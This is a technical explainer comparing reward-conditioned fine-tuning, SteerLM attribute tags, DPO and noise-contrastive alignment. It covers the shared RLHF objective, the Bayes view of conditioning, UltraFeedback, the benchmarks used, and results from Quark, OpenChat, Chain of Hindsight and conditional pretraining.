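# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning and preference-pair training: SteerLM, DPO and noise-contrastive alignment compared

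## From judgements of quality to a trained model

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, preference-pair training and noise-contrastive alignment are methods for training a language model on judgements of how good its responses are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it generates text by sampling one token at a time. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

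Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text that includes both good and bad writing. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a coding assistant. It should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them for users, but the code it writes should resemble the rarer good code in its training data. Developers try to make the model favour the better examples through fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training.

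### Supervised fine-tuning and the two forms of feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to turn judgements of quality into a trained model. Developers collect prompts x, each with a response y worth imitating, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make those responses more probable. The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log π_θ(y|x), averaged over the collection. The model is trained to copy every response in the collection, so a bad one does harm unless someone removes it, in which case the model learns nothing from it. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) give as one reason SFT alone falls behind methods that use judgements that the model cannot tell high-quality responses from low-quality ones.

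Judgements come in two forms. Reward data consist of prompts with one or more responses, each with a numerical score. Preference data consist of prompts with two responses, one marked chosen (y_w, for "winner") and the other rejected (y_l, for "loser"). Two scored responses to the same prompt can be turned into a preference pair unless their scores tie. Scores cannot be recovered from a pair, because it does not show how far apart the two responses were or whether either was good.

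Ratings and comparisons also take different amounts of work to collect. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* that K responses need K ratings but K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and ten need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons. This count somewhat overstates the advantage of ratings, since a person can put four responses in order without comparing every pair. Ratings also require annotators to agree on what a 7 means.

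A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so it can score responses that nobody has judged. Developers often build one by adding a final layer with a single output to an SFT model, and they can train it on preference data with the loss −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their hidden scores. The trained model scores each response separately, and evaluations such as *JudgeBench* (2024) count the response with the higher score as the preferred one. Some reward models return several numbers, such as the one in SteerLM, which predicts quality, toxicity, humour and four other attributes.

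### The objective and its solution

The established way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This training is online because the responses come from the model while it is learning, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of responses. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this distinction one of the main divisions in their survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*.

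Raising the score is only half of what RLHF optimises. The full objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − α · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which training starts, and the reward temperature α sets the size of the charge. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that are improbable under π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues, who write β where Chen and colleagues write α, give two reasons for the charge. A reward model is accurate only on text like that on which it was trained, and without the charge the language model can collapse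 onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before any of the methods compared here:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives to each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Without Z(x), π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/α).

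The proof takes a few lines. For a single prompt, the objective is the average over π of r − α log(π/π_ref), which equals −α times the average of log(π / (π_ref·exp(r/α))). The product π_ref·exp(r/α) is Z(x)·π*, by the definition of π*. Substituting it turns the objective into

α log Z(x) − α · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

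A smaller α makes π* favour higher-scored responses more strongly. If two responses are equally probable under π_ref and their scores differ by one point, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other at α = 1, about 7.4 times at α = 0.5, and about 22,000 times at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scored response; as α grows very large, π* returns to π_ref. At any α above zero, π* still depends on the starting model. A response that is a thousand times less probable than another under π_ref needs a score about 6.9α higher to become equally probable under π*.

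π* is impractical to compute directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and even a good estimate of Z(x) would not provide a model that writes token by token. RLHF approaches π* by trial and error, sampling responses from the model during training. DPO, InfoNCA and NCA (defined below) approach it through losses that need no sampling during training. All three treat r_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the score the trained model implicitly gives to a response.

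The claim that these methods share a target assumes ideal conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that InfoNCA and NCA reach π* assuming unlimited model capacity, and the two losses estimate Z(x) from a handful of responses. With real data the methods can produce different policies, so comparing them partly requires experiments. This derivation does not cover reward-conditioned fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary SFT loss and has no term that keeps the model close to π_ref.

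### How the methods sort

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues present as an alternative to RLHF, is a form of reward-conditioned SFT. Developers write a response's scores into the prompt as attribute tags, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", and train the model to produce that response to that prompt. Unlike DPO, SteerLM does not compare responses with each other during training, and low-scoring responses stay in the data with their scores attached. At inference, the prompt contains the tags for the desired response. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduces a dataset of attribute ratings, also describes SteerLM as conditioning on attribute values during training, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) builds a "SteerLM SFT" baseline by putting a list of attributes and levels before the question.

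Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The prompt contains no score during training or inference.

InfoNCA and NCA, the two noise-contrastive methods of Chen and colleagues, use numerical scores only in the loss, where the scores determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. These scores are the "explicit rewards" in the paper's title, but the model is not conditioned on them. It isn't given a score as input during training or use. Both methods also accept preference pairs, and on pairs InfoNCA becomes DPO.

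| Method | One training example | Effect of training | Score in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | A prompt and a response | Makes the response more probable | No |
| Reward-conditioned SFT, including SteerLM | A prompt with the score or tags written in, and the response that earned them | Makes the response more probable when that score is in the prompt | Yes, in training and at use |
| DPO | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one | Makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one | No |
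| InfoNCA | A prompt and several scored responses, or a pair | Fits the relative probabilities of the responses to their scores | No |
| NCA | A prompt and several scored responses, or a pair | Fits each response's probability, measured against π_ref, to its score | No |

As an example of the difference in data, suppose a judge scores responses A, B, C and D to the same prompt at 9, 8, 3 and 1 out of 10.

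Plain SFT would train on A, and perhaps B, and discard the other responses and all the scores. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning would make four training examples: the prompt with a 9 written in, followed by A; the prompt with an 8, followed by B; and so on down to D. SteerLM would do the same with several tags per response, so the judge, or a model trained to imitate the judge, would have to rate each response on every attribute.

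DPO trains on pairs, so someone has to choose which responses to pair. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first, used for Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, pairs the best response with one of the others at random, which here gives A over B, A over C or A over D. The second pairs A with each of the other three. The third uses all six pairs, including C over D, in which the "chosen" response is a poor one. None of these methods keeps the scores, so A over B and A over D enter training in the same form, although the gap is one point in the first pair and eight in the second.

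InfoNCA and NCA would use the whole set of four responses and their scores as a single example. RLHF would use the set only to train a reward model, and would then have the language model write new responses.

### UltraFeedback, the common training set

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one collection, UltraFeedback, which has just this shape. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each write a response. That produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses to a prompt in view at once. In a separate step it wrote a critique of each response on its own and gave it an overall score from 1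 to 10. (Chen and colleagues, who train on the dataset, give the scale as 0 to 10.)

For one prompt, about the best time to take vitamin D supplements, GPT-4 scored four responses on instruction-following. It gave Falcon-40B-Instruct's response a 3, its own a 4, and those from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. Reward data can keep the tied scores, but a method that needs a single chosen response must break the tie.

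The choice between the two kinds of score has some effect. Cui and colleagues trained two reward models on the same mixture of datasets, one with the average of the four aspect scores and the other with the overall score. The first picked the human-preferred response in 65.2% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and the second in 62.0%, but they were within about a point of each other on three other sets. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 applies a steadier standard when it rates four responses side by side. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average over the four sets, where guessing would give 50%. The scores therefore reflect human preferences, but only roughly.

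The responses in the collection come from other models, so training on them is offline, and the model being trained may assign many of them low probability from the start. Cui and colleagues removed 48 samples that overlapped with three test sets, including AlpacaEval, but did not check other benchmarks thoroughly.

### What the benchmarks measure

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the first request might be for a travel blog post and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that when GPT-4 compared answers in pairs, it agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn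 votes, excluding ties. The humans agreed with each other on 81%. Model judges also tend to favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a model's win rate against a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Both models respond to 805 instructions, and a judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The first version used an older baseline, text-davinci-003, which most later models beat easily, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

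The raw win rate depends heavily on answer length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in answer length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recomputes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. With this correction, the win rate under the same two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the better measure for methods that change the length of a model's answers.

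Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them on seven qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and kept 500. A judge model compares each response with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. Arena-Hard is better at telling similar models apart. Among 20 leading models of April 2024, it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. These figures come from Arena-Hard's own developers, but the gap is wide enough that any claim based on a tenth of a point on MT-Bench should be treated with caution.

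RewardBench tests reward models, so its results should be reported separately from the rest. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and the benchmark score is the share of items on which the reward model rates the better response higher. A reward model can do well on this test and still be a poor guide for training, because a language model trained on its ratings may start to write responses unlike any in the test.

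## Training a model to match a stated score

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning relies on the fact that a poor response to a prompt is still a correct example of a low-scoring response. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) argued that, for agents learning to control simulated robots, actions that led to a mediocre result are ideal training material for a policy that aims at a mediocre result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. If the training input includes the result of each attempt, ordinary supervised learning can use every recorded attempt.

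Training a language model to match a stated score spares developers from building pairs, keeping a reference model in memory or sampling from the model during training. It also keeps the scores, which pairs discard. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a single pair whose responses scored 9 and 8 out of 10. A model that fits the pair perfectly always writes the first response and never the second, although the two are nearly as good as each other. They add that a poor response, when paired with a worse one, gets the same reinforcement as a good one. A model trained on the scores can learn how good each response is. Zhang and colleagues add the scores to preference pairs, but their argument applies equally to plain supervised training.

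### The loss and the procedure

For a prompt x and a response y with score s, the loss is

−log π_θ(y|x,s), with s = r(x,y),

averaged over the reward data. The only change from SFT is the s after the bar, which in practice is a few extra tokens of text. A developer

1. scores every response in the collection, using annotators, a judge model or a reward model;
2. writes each response's own score into its prompt;
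3. fine-tunes the model with the usual SFT loss on the responses;
4. writes the highest score into the prompt whenever the model is in use.

Zhang and colleagues, for instance, put the score in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) during training, then request a score of 10 when the model is in use.

In the running example, where responses A, B, C and D scored 9, 8, 3 and 1, all four count equally in training. Training on D makes D more probable after a prompt that contains a 1. It affects what the model writes after a 9 only through the parameters that the two cases share. The loss has no term that lowers the probability of a response because it is poor. When the model is used, it avoids D because the prompt contains a 9, and D never appeared with a 9 during training.

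The method therefore works only if a few prompt tokens have a large effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues had trouble with this in their much smaller networks. Appending the target score to the input performed worse than multiplying it into the intermediate layers, which keeps the network from ignoring the score.

### What the model learns

Let p(y|x) be the distribution of responses in the training data (for UltraFeedback, the combined output of 17 models), and let p(s|x,y) be the probability that the judge gives response y the score s. For any prompt and score, the average loss is the entropy of p(y|x,s), which training cannot change, plus KL(p(·|x,s) ‖ π_θ(·|x,s)), which is zero only when the two distributions agree. With enough data and capacity, training therefore arrives at p(y|x,s), and Bayes' rule gives its form:

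p(y|x,s) = p(y|x) · p(s|x,y) / p(s|x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so p(y|x,s) is proportional to p(y|x)·p(s|x,y). If the judge always gives the same response the same score, p(s|x,y) is 1 for responses that score s and 0 for all others. The model then learns the data distribution restricted to responses with the requested score. In the running example, it writes A when asked for a 9 and C when asked for a 3.

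The distribution learned by conditioning on a score, p(y|x,s) ∝ p(y|x)·p(s|x,y), resembles the solution of the RLHF objective, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/α), in that both multiply a starting distribution by a factor that depends on the score. Here the starting distribution is the distribution of responses in the training data rather than π_ref. The exponential factor keeps growing with the score, whereas p(s|x,y) is largest for responses likely to receive the requested score, whether high or low. There is also no α to control how sharply the model separates good responses from bad ones, so this depends on how finely the scale divides them and how consistently the judge applies it.

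Kumar and colleagues showed how the two are related. They began with an objective much like that of RLHF, the highest expected return within a limit on the KL divergence from the existing data, and obtained a joint distribution of behaviour and score in which exp(score/α) multiplies the original. This distribution splits into two parts. The distribution of behaviour given the score does not change at all, and the whole exponential factor falls on the distribution of scores. Carried over to text, with a consistent judge and data drawn from π_ref, this becomes

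π*(y|x) = Σ_s p*(s|x) · p(y|x,s), where p*(s|x) ∝ p(s|x)·exp(s/α).

A developer could therefore sample from π* by drawing a target score from p* and conditioning the model on it. If A, B, C and D are equally common in the data, then at α = 1 the developer would request a 9 about 73% of the time, an 8 about 27% of the time, and a 3 or a 1 almost never. Always requesting the top score corresponds to the limit as α approaches zero.

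Reward-weighted regression is a more direct way to approach π* with supervised learning. It leaves the score out of the prompt and weights each example by exp(s/α). Kumar and colleagues expected unweighted training to be more stable, because exponential weights give most of the data almost no influence. In the running example at α = 1, the weights are so uneven that the four responses provide about as much statistical information as 1.7 equally weighted ones.

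The Bayes formula also implies that a judge's occasional mistakes can strongly affect the model when they involve a common kind of response. Suppose the judge gives a 9 to responses like A 60% of the time, to responses like B 30% of the time, and to responses like C, by mistake, 5% of the time. If the three kinds are equally common, a model asked for a 9 writes something like C about one time in twenty. If responses like C are ten times as common as each of the others, it writes them more than a third of the time.

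In this ideal case, conditioning has no advantage over filtering. A model trained only on responses that scored 9 would learn the same distribution as a conditioned model asked for a 9, mistakes included. If conditioning does better in practice, it must be because data are limited and the model learns things from responses with other scores that carry over to its 9s, such as vocabulary, facts, what the prompts are about and which features go with which scores. If the data contain no 10s, p(y|x,10) is undefined, so what the model writes when asked for a 10 depends on how it generalises.

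### Origins in control problems

The method comes from reinforcement learning for control. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), which appeared in the same month as the paper by Kumar and colleagues, proposed using rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. Its learner takes commands such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time!" and learns from past experience, some of it accidental, which actions fulfilled which commands.

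Kumar and colleagues' algorithm collects data during training. It draws a target score, lets the agent act with that target, and records the score the agent actually obtained. It then trains on all recent experience, labelled with the actual scores, and raises the targets. One version used the total reward from a given point on as the score, and the other used the advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected in that situation.

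The version with advantages worked much better. It outperformed TRPO, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, and roughly matched or beat PPO, which later became standard in RLHF, though Kumar and colleagues acknowledged a gap to the best methods of the time. On a fixed set of data from a mediocre agent, the version with total rewards did no better than plain imitation, probably because a total reward depends as much on the situation as on the action. The same problem applies to text, where a 6 might be the best response anyone managed to a hard prompt or the worst response to an easy one.

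In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind language models. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence of triples, each containing the reward still to come, the situation and the action, and trained a transformer to predict the actions. When using the model, the developer sets a desired total reward, and the program subtracts each reward from that total as the agent earns it. In a small demonstration, a model trained only on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest total reward as its target.

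Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine simulated locomotion datasets, where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-learning, the strongest conventional method in the comparison, averaged 63.9, and imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. Decision Transformer was competitive with conservative Q-learning on three of four Atari games but far behind on the fourth, Qbert (15.4 against 104.2, where 100 is a professional player's score).

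Roboticists still use the approach. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a way to learn from demonstrations that are suboptimal or come from a different task. The problem is simpler for language models because a response normally gets one score at the end, so the developer writes the score once and doesn't need to subtract anything from it along the way.

### What can stand in for the score

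The score in the prompt can be a rank instead of a number, as in *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). Quark starts from a pretrained model and repeats three steps. First, the model writes continuations of the training prompts, and a scoring program rates them and adds them to a pool. Second, the algorithm sorts the pool by score and divides it into K groups of equal size, each with its own new token. Third, the model trains on examples from all the groups, with the group's token before the prompt. From the second round onwards, the model writes its continuations with the top group's token before the prompt, so the pool improves as training goes on.

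Quark is thus an online method. It also differs from plain conditional fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the loss for departing from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence at each token. This penalty weights tokens by the original model's probabilities, whereas the KL term in the RLHF objective weights them by the trained model's.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark mainly on toxicity. They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, using K = 5 and scoring toxicity with Google's Perspective API. For each of 10,000 test prompts, they drew 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score and whether any continuation was toxic.

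| | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Perplexity here measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model. Quark's lead over PPO grew on creative-writing prompts unlike those in training, where Quark produced toxic continuations for 1.8% of prompts and PPO for 4.8%. The same API supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the human ratings are an important check. On the original kind of prompt, raters found Quark and PPO equally toxic overall, judging each less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons. They judged Quark more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO more fluent in 18%. Overall, Quark seems to have matched PPO on toxicity while producing more natural text with a simpler training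 procedure.

Much of Quark's success came from sampling continuations from the model as it trained. When the continuations came only from the original GPT-2, the average highest toxicity on the validation prompts was 0.291, compared with 0.194 for the full method. Conditional fine-tuning on a fixed dataset lacks this step. Lu and colleagues also found that using more groups made the text less toxic but slightly less fluent. The Bayes formula predicts the drop in toxicity, since a narrower top group has a higher average score.

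A model that has learned to write the worst responses on request can be hazardous, because users may request them. Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete the tokens for Quark's low-scoring groups before release, which makes such requests harder but doesn't entirely remove the behaviour. Developers can't take this precaution when the score is ordinary text in the prompt.

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) scored responses without a judge. Their data were about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, around 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. They treated the source as a two-level score, labelled the speakers in each conversation with the name of the model used, and used the GPT-4 label at inference. GPT-4's answers are better on average, and obtaining the label takes no extra work. When they used the GPT-3.5 label at inference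 instead, performance fell substantially, so the model had learned to distinguish the sources.

Wang and colleagues call their training method Conditioned-RLFT. They derive it from the RLHF objective, but replace the pretrained reference model with π_c(y|x,c), the distribution of responses from source c. If r_c is the fixed reward for source c, the solution is proportional to π_c(y|x,c)·exp(r_c/β), and one can fit it by supervised learning with a weight on each example. They set the weights to 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for the rest.

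Weighted and unweighted conditional training aim at the same distribution, π_c(y|x,c). The reward is the same for every response from a given source, so the exponential factor in the derivation cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The weights can therefore help only by changing how much each source influences the shared parameters. At a weight of 0.1, the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations count for about 6,400, which nearly balances the two sources. Dropping the weights lowered the average win rate over three chat benchmarks by 3.3 points (77.3 to 74.0), while dropping the labels and keeping the weights lowered it by 16.8.

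Verbal feedback f can replace the score s without changing the form of the Bayes formula. The model then learns p(y|x,f), proportional to p(y|x)·p(f|x,y), which favors responses likely to have drawn that comment. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) used verbal feedback in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* and added comparison. Each training example contains a prompt followed by two responses, each with a verdict such as "Bad" or "Good", so the model learns to produce the second response after seeing the first and its verdict. At use, the prompt ends with "Good". Because the two responses are often similar, the model could learn to copy the first, so Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

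Seventy-five hired raters compared the output of models trained with Chain of Hindsight and other methods, built on open models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On summaries, they preferred Chain of Hindsight to ordinary conditional fine-tuning 42.3% to 29.6%, and to RLHF with PPO 45.3% to 30.8%, and the rest were ties. Showing the model two responses together therefore seems to teach it more than showing it a single labelled response. The benefit depended on model size, and the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT.

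Richer wording added little. Liu and colleagues compared their default mix, which included phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", with a version that used only the two bare labels. Raters called 74.3% of the comparisons a tie, preferred the version with phrases in 15.1% and preferred the bare labels in 10.6%. (The text of the paper gives 14.1% and 11.6% for the last two figures.) But this was a weak test of verbal feedback, because the phrases were templates filled in from the ratings and contained no more information about a response than the labels did. A comment such as "correct, but it ignores the second question" would give the model information that no single score can. Liu and colleagues left such open-ended comments to later work.

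### Scores from the start of pretraining

All of these methods take a model that has already learned to imitate bad text and teach it when not to. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it would be better to attach scores from the start of training. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens, separately to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data. In conditional training, they put a good or bad marker before each segment, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The trained model then generates text starting from the good marker. They found that marking each segment worked substantially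 better than marking whole documents.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways to use the same scores: filtering out low-scoring documents; unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens in bad segments; reward-weighted regression; and a variant that weights by advantage. For each model, it reports the average score of 4,096 samples and, as a rough guide to general ability, the model's divergence from GPT-3.

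Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of the samples about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was the only method never beaten by another on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. It slightly exceeded ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but not on programming problems. The two weighted methods barely improved the scores and reduced general ability. These results and OpenChat's results without labels support Kumar and colleagues' preference for conditioning over exponential weights. In Kumar and colleagues' own control tasks, however, adding weights to conditioning helped considerably.

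Korbak and colleagues then pretrained some models in the ordinary way and added feedback only for the last part of the data. On personal information, models trained conditionally throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). Models given feedback on only the last 1.6 billion tokens scored 0.0018, and those given it on only the last 300 million scored 0.0023. Even 300 million tokens is about a tenth of the data, far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

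The difference was larger when Korbak and colleagues had another language model search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would draw out bad behaviour. On personal information, the fine-tuned model was as bad after one round as the model trained with feedback throughout was after ten. Neither model was safe, since their scores worsened with every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

These models are tiny by current standards, and simple programs can check all three aims. Helpfulness is harder to score one sentence at a time. But the compute needed for scoring is not a serious obstacle, because the scorer can be far smaller than the model being trained and may not have to rate everything. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google put such markers in only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity.

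### Conditioning against filtering

The simplest way to use scores is to discard the low-scored responses and train on the rest. The prompt then needs no score, so there is no risk that users will request a low-scored response. Four of the projects report figures for both filtering and training with scores in the prompt.

| Work | Measure | Best data only | All data, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
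| Chen, Lu and colleagues | Three locomotion tasks, higher is better | 43.1, 65.9, 80.9 | 42.6, 67.6, 74.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Average highest toxicity, lower is better | 0.263 | 0.194 |
| Wang and colleagues | Average win rate (%), without weights | 64.5 | 74.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Points by which Chain of Hindsight wins on summaries, lower is better | 15.8 | 12.7 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues included their comparison to find out whether Decision Transformer was in effect imitating a good subset of the data, and on these three tasks it seems that it was. The filtering figures somewhat overstate how well filtering works, because they come from the best of several cut-offs, which can only be found by trying each in the simulator. But the data came from a single mediocre agent, so neither approach had much difference in quality to exploit, and imitating all of the data did nearly as well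 (43.1, 63.9 and 77.3).

Quark's figure for filtering comes from a run that trained only on the top group, without tokens. Another run also trained only on the top group but kept its token. Toxicity fell to 0.115, well below the full method, while perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the variety of word pairs dropped by almost half. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to a narrow set of texts. A token that is the same in every example carries no information about the score, so the large gap between these two runs is hard to explain, and neither run cleanly measures the effect of filtering.

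OpenChat has the clearest result in favour of conditioning. Training on only the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations gave a higher average score than training on all 70,000 without labels (64.5 against 52.7), and adding the weaker conversations back with labels gained almost ten points more. One number in the filtered model's row must be wrong, because its three benchmark scores average 67.9, not 64.5, but the conditioned model would still be ahead at 67.9. Most of its lead comes from the 80 questions of MT-Bench, where it beat GPT-3.5 in 52.8% of comparisons and the filtered model did so in 33.4%.

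Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare the conditioned model directly with the SFT model trained only on preferred responses. Chain of Hindsight beat the conditioned model by a slightly smaller margin than it beat the SFT model, which suggests a small advantage for conditioning.

Filtering did best in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments, ranking first or second on the scores for every task. It produced cleaner Python than conditional training and was the only method to match ordinary pretraining on programming problems when the model had a hundred attempts at each. On the personal information and Python tasks, however, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. The researchers kept the number of training tokens fixed, so the filtered model trained on a smaller set of documents several times.

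The pattern fits the Bayes argument. Both approaches target the same distribution, and conditioning does better where good examples are scarce, as with OpenChat's 6,000 conversations, or where filtering removes a lot of otherwise useful text. Where good examples are plentiful, or the data vary little in quality, filtering does about as well. UltraFeedback looks like a favourable case for filtering, because keeping the best of the four responses to each prompt leaves about 64,000 examples and keeps every prompt. For some prompts, though, even the best response is poor. Filtering by rank still trains the model to imitate that response, while conditioning trains the model to associate it with a low score, such as 3.

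## Training a model on attribute tags: SteerLM and its successors

A response might score 3 out of 10 because it is false, rude, or correct but four times too long, and a model conditioned on a single score gets the same label for all of these faults. Attribute tags replace the single score with several, one for each quality the developer cares about.

### The case for several attributes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, describe three users, two of whom prefer one response while the third prefers another. A reward model with a single output learns the majority's preference, so a language model trained on it serves the third user badly. With separate tags, each user can request a different combination of attribute values from the same model. Some may want a high value on an attribute that developers normally keep low. Dong and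 colleagues give the example of game characters, whose lines may need to be toxic.

A model trained on overall judgements may also learn to write at length whether or not the extra text is useful, because people tend to prefer longer responses. To reduce this risk, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity for *HelpSteer*. If verbosity has its own tag, a developer can ask for a very helpful response of moderate length.

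The attributes are correlated, however. Among the 37,120 responses in HelpSteer, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Together the four account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Very few examples would therefore match a request for high helpfulness and low correctness.

The Bayes formula for a single score s also holds for a list of tags a. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tags. Seven tags with ten values each make ten million combinations, while SteerLM's original training data contained about 400,000 conversations. For most combinations, the data contains no exact match, and the model has to generalise from similar examples.

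### SteerLM's four steps

SteerLM starts with an attribute prediction model, which takes a prompt and a response and writes out the tags. Dong and colleagues trained it on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with 13 human ratings per response. They kept seven (quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness) and dropped those that no user should be able to turn up, such as hate speech. They converted each rating from a number between 0 and 1 to a whole number from 0 to 9. The loss is

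−Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | x, y, a_<t),

where a_t is the t-th token of the tags and a_<t the tokens before it. This is the ordinary SFT loss with the tags as the text to predict.

In the second step, the attribute prediction model relabels the training data. It replaces the human ratings in OpenAssistant and adds tags to HH-RLHF, a set of 348,600 conversations from Anthropic that had no attribute ratings. Dong and colleagues replaced the human ratings because individual annotators make mistakes and some give top marks more readily than others. A model trained on all of their ratings should even out both problems, though any consistent error it makes affects the whole dataset.

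The third step is attribute-conditioned SFT. Starting again from a base model, the developer minimises

−Σ_t log P_φ(y_t | x, a, y_<t).

The text is the same as in the first step with the tags and the response swapped round, and the loss now covers only the response. One of the test questions was "How can I increase my productivity while working from home?" The model receives a system prompt, this question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and then the tags:

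`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

It then writes the response. In a longer conversation, each of the assistant's turns has its own tags.

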